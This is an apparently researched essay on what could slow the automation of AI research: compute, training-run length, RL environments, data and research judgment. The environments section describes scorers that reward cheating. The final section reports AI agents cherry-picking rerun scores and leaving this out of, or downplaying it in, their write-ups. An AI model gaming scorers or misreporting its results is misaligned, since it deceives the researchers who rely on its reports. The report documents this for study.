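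That result depends on how the model measures automation. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

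But a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Deciding whether a surprising result is real might take an experienced researcher an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of coding. If a lab has many such tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than the model predicts, which is close to Newman's remaining worry. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which most of the researchers in the 2024 interviews considered the main constraint. And it counts AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, so it does not cover the large improvements in judgement that Greenblatt's estimates rely on.

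### Evidence that both sides can explain

Newman and Greenblatt both co-wrote *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the report, participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. Some expected progress to explode, with each advance helping to overcome the next bottleneck. Others expected automation to continue but progress to fizzle out as each improvement became harder to find. In another picture, based on Amdahl's law, AI never manages certain activities, and those set the pace of progress.

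Workshop participants also discussed an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. None of the models above includes this possibility. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the list of tasks is fixed, so the human share can only shrink as AI improves. If new human tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, people could stay central to research even as it speeds up a great deal.

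Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away what the other finds. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, sceptics can say those were the easy ones to specify and check. The report still recommends collecting better evidence from inside the companies, such as how often people have to review or correct work they give to AI, and whether researchers keep having to take on new tasks that are hard to automate. Companies currently release such information only when they choose to.

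## Experiment compute and training time

Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 expected experiments to hold back a lab even if it had as many researchers as it wanted. Such a lab may have too few chips to test its researchers' ideas, or it may have plenty and still have to wait months for a training run to finish. Buying more chips relieves a shortage but does less to shorten the wait.

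### How labs divide their chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about half of its $16.3 billion compute budget for 2025 on research and development (R&D), which includes training its models. Anthropic spent a larger share on R&D that year, $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

Only a minority of R&D compute spending goes to the final training run that produces a named model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share for OpenAI and two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before going public.

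| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, and models they never released. These estimates are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's figure comes from one model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

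If OpenAI divided its R&D compute the same way in 2025, final runs took about 5% of its total compute spending and other research about 45%. Cancelling every final run would then have given researchers only about 11% more compute. To run many more experiments, the lab would have to use chips that now serve paying customers or acquire more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

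Research compute is scarce, but its supply is far from fixed. It is harder to say what happens if the supply of AI researchers grows much faster than the supply of compute.

### Measuring whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more compute per employee. If it buys a lot more, the two are easy to exchange, and if it hardly changes the mix, it needs them in fairly fixed proportions. Assuming that each company chooses the cheapest mix for a given amount of research, the elasticity of substitution σ is the slope in this equation:

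$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the average wage and $r$ is the price of a unit of compute.

The 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wage figures come partly from company accounts and partly from job adverts and salary websites. Compute prices are based on rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Research compute is the weakest estimate. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of the compute each company used to train its known models, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

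They also tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the measure that the critic of *Slow corporations* preferred, the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number of these near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by the compute used for training, $T$, times a factor $x$ for how far researchers can scale down. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, $x$ is 1,000. The equation then gains a term:

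$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T+\text{constant}$$

| | Total research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error allowing for doubtful data | 0.66 | 0.42 |

An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that extra researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

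An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. A lab starts by spending equal amounts on staff and compute. Wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the lab ends up spending four times as much on compute as on staff. Its compute per employee has grown 40-fold, and such a large increase in the input that became cheaper implies a σ of 1.6. But suppose its largest models now take 100 times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs ten times what it did, and the lab runs only 0.4 times as many per employee. This implies a σ of 0.4, because the lab is spending a growing share of its budget on something that has become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't easily do without it.

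Whitfill and Wu point out that if the version with total compute were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes enormously. This favours the version with near-frontier experiments, but its data are worse. Research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through $x$. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second equation, and the only thing left to explain is headcount, which makes it less impressive that the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

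The ratio of one third is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other R&D as for final training runs in 2024. The two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio does not affect the estimate for near-frontier experiments if the true ratio stayed the same, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but a change in the ratio between 2014 and 2024 could badly distort it.

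### What the elasticity means for runaway progress

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve is

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $F$ combines research compute $K$ with labour $L$, including AI labour. The exponent $\phi$ measures whether earlier progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

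If σ is above 1, labour alone can keep raising $F$, and progress explodes when $\phi+\lambda$ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how high $F$ can go, and progress explodes only when $\phi$ is greater than 1. But if $\phi$ were greater than 1, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Compute can also prevent an explosion when σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling. An explosion then requires $\phi+(1-\gamma)\lambda>1$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of compute in research. Economists often combine the exponents into the returns to research effort, $r=\lambda/(1-\phi)$. When σ is above 1, $r$ has to exceed 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, which would meet that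 condition. But if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, $r$ has to exceed 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a similar calculation, in which compute reduces the returns to about a third of their value, bringing them below 1.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Which of the two estimates is more accurate depends mostly on whether labs need experiments close to full size. Labs avoid many of these large experiments by training models at several small sizes, measuring how performance changes with size, and extending the trend to larger models.

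Suppose a new method reduces a small model's errors by 3%, but the benefit shrinks by one percentage point with every tenfold increase in model size. A lab that tested the method only at one small size would adopt it, while a lab that tested it at three sizes would predict that the benefit disappears in a model a thousand times larger. This prediction works as long as the trend continues, but it can fail when a method only helps models that have reached a certain ability. For example, one of Forethought's interviewees thought that learning from human feedback would have failed on GPT-1 and GPT-2.

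Small experiments have been successful so far, but compute could still limit research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, $x$, the size of an experiment as a fraction of the largest model, affects neither the estimate of σ (the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor) nor the conditions for an intelligence explosion if it stays constant. If experiments must always be at least a thousandth of the size of the largest model, they need more compute whenever that model grows. Compute stops being a hard limit only if researchers keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller fractions of full size, which AI researchers might be good at, or if the lab stops making its models larger.

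Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. Very small experiments already allow some useful predictions, and further research may improve those predictions, but small experiments may also become less informative as the largest models grow. The evidence from past progress is also mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It also notes that algorithmic progress has depended on labs continually adding compute, so progress might have been slower on a fixed number of chips.

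*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that a lab give researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes to test how much compute limits their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, compute would be less of a constraint than most researchers believe. It would also help to check whether the smaller-budget teams' discoveries still worked in the lab's largest model, since a team with few chips might look productive only because nobody had tried its ideas at full size.

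### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks compute limits AI research less than economists' estimates suggest. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the maximum speed those estimates imply when labour is unlimited and compute is fixed. If labour and compute have equal weights, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a maximum of $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times today's speed, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

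| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.87 | 102x |
| 0.91 | 1,024x |
| 1 | No maximum |

Writers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which gives a maximum of about six. Davidson says economists' estimates range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87 and argues that the true value for AI research is higher.

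Part of the argument is that studies of factories are a poor guide to AI labs. They mostly cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could change it by factors of thousands. Studies of longer periods also find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. The studies also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

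These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not show that the true value is higher. Whitfill and Wu's study of AI companies, which came out a few months later, found an even lower elasticity in one of its two versions. Reorganising a lab may also require experiments to find out which new methods work.

Davidson also argues that the low maximum speeds are implausible in themselves, because unlimited AI researchers could design much better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every piece of software. A maximum below 10 seems implausible to Davidson, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A maximum of at least 30 would put σ between about 0.83 and 1. Forethought's own interviews only partly support that range, because with equal weights, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times as much labour corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93.

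The maximum also depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights, and nobody has measured the weights. At a σ of 0.83, the maximum is 32 with equal weights, 6 if compute has a weight of 0.7, and about 400 if it has a weight of 0.3.

Another reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those stay scarce because the frontier advances too. Davidson responds that this argument predicts a slowdown in algorithmic progress over the past decade, which did not happen. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

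This is a strong argument against an elasticity near zero, unless labs were short of staff rather than experiments at the time. With an elasticity that low, extra staff could not have made up for the missing experiments. The argument is weaker against an elasticity of, say, 0.6. Labs hired many more researchers over the same decade, and those researchers may have sustained progress by getting more from each experiment. That could become harder as the opportunities for improvement run out.

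Davidson's last reply is that a lab needs only one low-compute way to improve AI. For example, it could give an existing model better instructions and tools without running large experiments. Nobody knows how much progress such methods allow, and a lab that has to rely on them still loses whatever it would have gained from large experiments.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages but could do so later. The difference between a σ of 0.83 and 1 has little effect while AI multiplies a lab's labour by 10 to 1,000, but a large effect when it multiplies labour by 100,000 or more. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, algorithms alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) 100,000-fold within a year.

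### Queues, scheduling and failures

These models leave out the time jobs spend waiting for chips, because they assume researchers can use compute whenever they like. Companies allocate chips by time of day as well as by the value of the research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce its costs.

Waiting times can rise steeply when AI makes experiments easier to write. In the simplest model of a queue, one machine runs jobs that arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. If the machine is busy 80% of the time and a job takes a day on average, jobs wait four days on average. If researchers submit more jobs and the machine is busy 95% of the time, the average wait grows to 19 days. Waits are much shorter on a real cluster, which runs many jobs at once, but they also rise steeply as the cluster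 approaches full use. A job that needs thousands of chips must also wait until enough of them are free at the same time. The scheduler can hold chips idle until it has enough, or run small jobs first and make the large one wait longer.

A busy cluster can still waste much of its computing power. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 15–35% of their maximum speed in a typical pretraining run, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They expect experiments to do worse because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. AI labour can directly increase the supply of compute by reducing this waste. Raising the speed from 20% to 30% of the maximum helps research as much as buying 50% more chips.

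Hardware failures matter most in large runs, where thousands of chips work in step and one faulty chip can stop them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If each chip in a cluster of that size stopped the run once in five years, the run would stop about every 2.7 hours.

Engineers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, so that they don't have to start again from the beginning after a failure. If they save every half hour, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. If the restart takes another ten minutes, a run that should take 90 days takes about 105. With 160,000 equally reliable chips, failures would come every 16 minutes and the run would rarely reach the next checkpoint. The lab would need more frequent checkpoints, spare chips that can take over immediately, and much faster restarts. AI agents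 that diagnose faults at night could save time, but they cannot recover the work done since the last checkpoint.

### Runs that last three months

Even a run without failures takes a long time. Chan and colleagues say that long training runs currently take three months or more, and add that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit progress. Training adjusts the model in small steps, each starting from the result of the last. More chips can make a step faster or let it use more data, but the steps must still happen in order, however many chips or researchers the lab has.

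According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), leading labs release new frontier models one to two years apart. If three months of that time go to a training run that can't start until the research is done, cutting the research time to zero would make releases four to eight times as frequent. Labs continue their research during a run, but an architecture they discover in the second week has to wait for the next run. The AI researchers also can't benefit from the new model until its training is far enough along for them to use it.

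A lab can shorten a three-month training run to one month by giving the model a third of the compute. If algorithms improve about 2.5 times a year, the average rate implied by the 700-fold gain since 2019, the lab gives up around 14 months of progress. At ten times that rate, it gives up only about six weeks. Faster progress would also favor shorter runs. If training efficiency doubled every month, a lab that wanted the best possible model in three months would do better to wait a month and train for two than to start at once.

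Forethought therefore expects training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up. It estimates, with wide uncertainty, that algorithmic efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If the lab also has to halve its training time, it needs a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the lab needs two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

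The delay is much longer if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. Forethought models this case by assuming software already improves about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. In practice, some other limit would stop it first.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining needed | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
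|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining at least doubles the time in every row, although progress still explodes. The model assumes that half the compute goes to continuous further training and, optimistically, that everything the AI learned in the first run carries over. A lab that changed the architecture and had to start from scratch would lose that training and have to wait for the new AI to catch up with the old one.

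### Avoiding the long run

A lab can keep improving its existing model instead of pretraining a new one. It can give the model better tools and instructions, or continue post-training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from scored attempts. The "no retraining" column shows an optimistic version of this, in which every improvement takes effect immediately.

Post-training takes time too. If a model practises tasks that take a day each and learns from them in 50 successive rounds, it needs at least 50 days, even if thousands of copies practise in parallel. Post-training also does not change the basic architecture, so using a discovery about architecture still requires a new training run. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much repeated post-training can improve a model. Because labs can use post-training between runs, a three-month run probably does not limit the speed of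 every improvement, but it may still limit the speed of the largest ones.

More efficient training shortens a training run only if the lab accepts a weaker model than a longer run would produce. So far, labs have tended to use efficiency gains to build better models. Competition could push them toward better models or shorter runs, since a company may want the most capable model or want to release one before its rivals do.

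Smaller tests save both chips and time, to the extent that they predict full-size results. Stopping weak tests early mainly saves chips. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, and testing each one fully takes ten days on one block of chips, or 1,000 block-days in total. If the lab drops the worst 80 after two days, it needs only 360 block-days, so it can test nearly three times as many ideas with the same chips. But the best idea still takes ten days to test, and the lab will drop good ideas that start slowly. It can estimate how many by fully testing a few of the 80 it would have dropped, which uses some of the chip time it saved.

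## Data and training environments

A lab with plenty of chips also needs good material to train its models on. For reinforcement learning, it needs training environments with tasks and automatic scorers. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the scorer determines what the model learns. For a post in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them. Labs began with mathematics and coding and now also want many office tasks, such as filing expense reports.

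*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) gives an example set in an invented manufacturing company. A manager asks whether the Asia-Pacific suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The model has to find the right delivery records, work out that 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) arrived on time, and compare this with the company's target of 90%. The environment includes traps, such as an 85% target for a different measure and a table that shows only 50 rows at a time. The scorer checks the percentage, the target and the conclusion.

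### From a missing skill to a finished task

Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that builds coding tasks for AI labs, puts one engineer in charge of each task. The engineer takes about a week to finish it. The table combines Mechanize's description with figures from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Step | What people still do | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a skill | Find something useful that current models do badly | Start of the week |
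| Write the task | Supply a realistic problem and build the simulated software | About $20,000 for a copy of a website, $300,000 for a good copy of Slack |
| Build the scorer | Decide what counts as success and direct the AI agents that write the tests | Usually quick for a first version |
| Check the scorer | Read the models' attempts and fix the scorer, many times over | The longest step |
| Calibrate difficulty | Drop tasks that are too easy or impossible | 64 or 128 attempts per task |
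| Train | Monitor the run | About $2,400 of computing per task |

A finished task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex coding tasks cost $20,000. For tasks outside coding, expert time is a large part of the cost. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), so $2,000 buys five hours of a lawyer's work.

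Mechanize's engineers rarely write code, because AI agents do it faster. They spend most of their time making the scorer reliable. Ordinary software tests give the same result every time, but the instructions must specify exactly what the tests check. An AI judge with a list of criteria is more flexible but less consistent, so Mechanize uses both.

A scorer may reward cheating, as when a model finds the solution in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. It may also reject good work. In one of Mechanize's examples, the instructions told the model to push its work to the main branch of a project. The model did so in its own copy, but the scorer checked the original and gave it zero. To find and fix such faults, engineers have to let a model attempt the task, read what it did, change the scorer and try again. They have to wait for the model to finish each round, which can take a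 long time on hard tasks.

A task's difficulty matters because common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

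The $2,400 figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). It assumes that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at $15 per million. With 64 attempts, one training run costs $480 per task, and a lab might use the task in five runs, for a total of $2,400. The paper concludes that labs should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, because a cheap task would waste expensive computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work for Mechanize, which benefits if labs agree, and $15 is the price customers paid for a model's output, not the cost of producing it. But the basic point holds even if computing costs half as much.

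Labs can afford many tasks at these prices. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The people they interviewed found quality control harder than finding experts or money. For example, someone has to catch any contractors who secretly let an AI model do the work.

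### Why a bad scorer spoils the rest

Good work at the other steps cannot make up for a faulty scorer, just as it cannot make up for a failed step in Kremer's O-ring model. If the scorer rewards the wrong behaviour, realistic software and more chips only help the model learn that behaviour better.

Small scoring errors matter most on hard tasks. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, about 1% of the passing attempts are false on a task that the model solves half the time, but a third are false on a task that it solves 2% of the time. In the second case, training rewards a trick that fools the scorer half as often as the real solution, and the trick may be easier to learn. Repeating the task does not average the error out, because each round of training makes the trick more common.

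A broken task can also look like a valuable hard one. Noronha and colleagues had an AI system generate 350 office tasks, and 57% of them were hard for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After repairs, 280 tasks remained, of which 39% were hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 110, so faults in the tasks caused much of the apparent difficulty.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect training. They had AI generate 500 websites with tasks for web agents and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. A small agent trained on the repaired sites succeeded at 58.7% of tasks on sites it had not seen. Leaving out the check for impossible tasks reduced the share of possible tasks by a fifth, to 75.6%, and the agent's success rate by a third, to 38.5%. The agent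 was tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers may not apply to large models.

Even careful human checking misses faults. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose problems human engineers had screened, after finding substantive faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data companies. According to the same report, labs check the data they buy by training a model with and without it and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is bad. This comparison catches data that does not help, but it may miss a scorer that rewards cheating if the lab measures improvement with a similar scorer.

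The damage can spread to later models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reports that labs reuse simulated websites for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. If a scorer marked a cheating attempt as a success, later models may learn from it as an example of good work. But the comparison with an O-ring is too pessimistic in one respect, because a lab can remove one bad task from thousands, whereas the shuttle could not fly without the seal.

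### Whether each skill needs its own data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce models that are good at everything. In Reed's view, models get good at what they practise, and labs lack the material for models to practise most kinds of work. Programmers left their code on the internet, so a model that learns to predict that text learns to program. For most other work, the internet holds descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. A model trained on such text can learn to write convincing strategy tips for the board game Dominion without learning to win.

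Reed replies that better algorithms, which could learn more from each example, don't help when there are no examples. Simulations would not supply the missing data either, because some of the necessary facts do not exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until somebody offers it to them. Labs would therefore have to use their models in one industry after another and learn from the results, which takes time.

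High data prices give this argument some support, because labs would hardly pay them if their models could learn the same things from public text. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a full record of a piece of work. According to 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), Mercor, which supplies AI labs with data and experts, has been offering failed or acquired startups up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, emails and chat logs.

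The argument depends mainly on how much practice at one task helps with others. Reed cites Mechanize's process, in which an engineer spends a week on one weakness, as a sign that labs have to add skills one at a time. But this only shows how much work goes into a task, and a model might still learn something general from that task. A model that learns to read past the first 50 rows of a supplier table may do the same with medical records. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said models trained on many checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. But a founder they interviewed said mathematics tasks do not transfer very well to other skills. Reed thinks labs would have demonstrated wide transfer by now if they had found it. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence, since labs keep many of their training results secret.

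### Models that write their own tasks

Even if every skill needs its own data, people may not have to produce it. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data, which models generate themselves. A model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and the model learns from the ones that succeed. *ReSyn* (2026) applies this method to reasoning puzzles whose answers can be checked by code.

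AI can also build the environments. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), AI models copy websites and write tasks for them. Each task comes with a program that simulates it to confirm it is possible. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) turns a plain request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty, into complete environments, and discards any that still fail its checks after three retries.

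Checking the scorer is harder to automate. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every scorer to give 0 at the start of a task and 1 when the task is complete. This rules out some broken scorers, but a scorer that checks only whether a report exists would still pass, even though it would accept a blank page. *UI-Mate* therefore has a second stage, which tests whether the scorer matches the instructions.

Generating tasks automatically could save labs a lot of money. The *AutoGym* system generated 600 tasks in under ten hours at $2–4 each, while labs usually pay $200–2,000 per task. But the $2–4 covers only generation, and in the experiment with office tasks, human inspectors checked every task that the system kept. If an inspector who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each task, checking adds $50 per task, more than ten times the cost of generating it. People also still do much of the work that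 labs buy. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026 and that it pays about two thirds of its revenue to human contractors.

Self-generated practice works best where a computer can check results quickly and completely, as with formal proofs in mathematics. Code with thorough tests comes close, although tests can miss poor design. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass one set of automatic tests. Work such as legal advice is usually scored by an expert or an AI judge. Noronha and colleagues consider scoring open-ended tasks without AI judges an open problem.

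Chan and colleagues expect AI research to suit this method, because agents can change a training program, run it and measure the effect. Data is therefore less likely to limit AI's progress at AI research than at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. A lab's models could improve quickly on those benchmarks while hardly getting better at running a business.

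Chan and colleagues expect more difficulty in fields such as biology, where feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. Fifty successive rounds of practice would take more than four years if each took a month to produce a laboratory result. A good simulation would shorten the wait, but someone would first have to compare it with real experiments.

### A shortage of data or a slow pipeline

A lab has a shortage of data when the data it needs does not exist or nobody will sell it, and a slow pipeline when it could produce the data but needs time and people to do so. Forecasts that AI will run out of internet text are about a shortage.

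In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the internet offers about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. If trends continued, language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. This would happen sooner if companies trained models on unusually large amounts of text for their size, which makes a model of a given ability cheaper to run. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times, which according to Epoch AI makes the stock two to five times as large. Chan and colleagues cite the study for the view that the supply will grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress past 2028.

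If this forecast is right, labs cannot keep improving models just by adding more public text. Finding more of it would not help for long, because if the largest training sets double every year, a stock five times as large lasts only 2.3 years longer. But labs can still use the old text and add private data, other kinds of data such as video, and synthetic data, so progress could continue after 2028. The forecast does not cover training environments.

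How much a shortage of text matters also depends on what drove past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data may never become the bottleneck. Reed cites other writers who attribute most of the gains to better data rather than better algorithms. If they are right, much of what people call algorithmic progress depends on careful data work, and a lab that automates only its algorithm research will speed up less than it expects.

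The main problem with training environments is a slow pipeline. If 30 engineers each finish a task in a week, hiring 30 more doubles the number of tasks, but each one still takes a week. Faster coding agents may not shorten that week much either. If checking the scorer takes four of the five working days and AI does everything else ten times faster, the task still takes 4.1 days.

A lab can often avoid waiting by building environments in advance, while other research continues. The week's wait matters more when the lab discovers a weakness late, or when each task has to be based on the newest model's mistakes. Tasks also become too easy as models learn to solve them, so if models improved five times as fast, the lab would need about five times as many new tasks in the same period. This may be manageable for web tasks, since Zhang and colleagues' system takes 18 minutes to check and repair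 a website with its tasks. For legal work that only experts can judge, the lab would need five times as many hours from lawyers, unless each task taught the model more.

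## Choosing experiments and interpreting results

Even with enough chips and good data, a lab has to decide which experiments to run and what their results mean, a skill researchers call research taste. The researchers Owen interviewed thought AI's weaknesses in reasoning, novelty and reliability would make this skill hard to automate.

Research judgment can hold a lab back because it takes time. In the hypothetical ten-day cycle, design and evaluation take a day each, so if people kept doing both at today's speed, the lab could never go more than five times as fast. Judgment also determines how much the lab learns from the other eight days, because a pointless experiment teaches little even with perfect code and a fast cluster.

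### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can do a whole research project, from idea to write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that an agent's method achieves.

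The training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not include the SDPO paper, and neither model had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI later tested two newer models whose training data probably included the paper.

| Model | Had it seen the paper? | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Apparently adapted older methods | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% at similar training time |
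| Fable 5 | No | Proposed a method that had no real effect | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Partly rebuilt SDPO without saying so | Best score, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably | Tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments | Below SDPO |

Sol has two scores because its method made training much slower. The 35% is a generous reading, and the 15% comes from comparing the methods after similar amounts of time. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but say progress has been exceptionally fast.

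The agents also misreported their results. When they got stuck, both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average, so a method with no effect looks like an improvement. Their transcripts show both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

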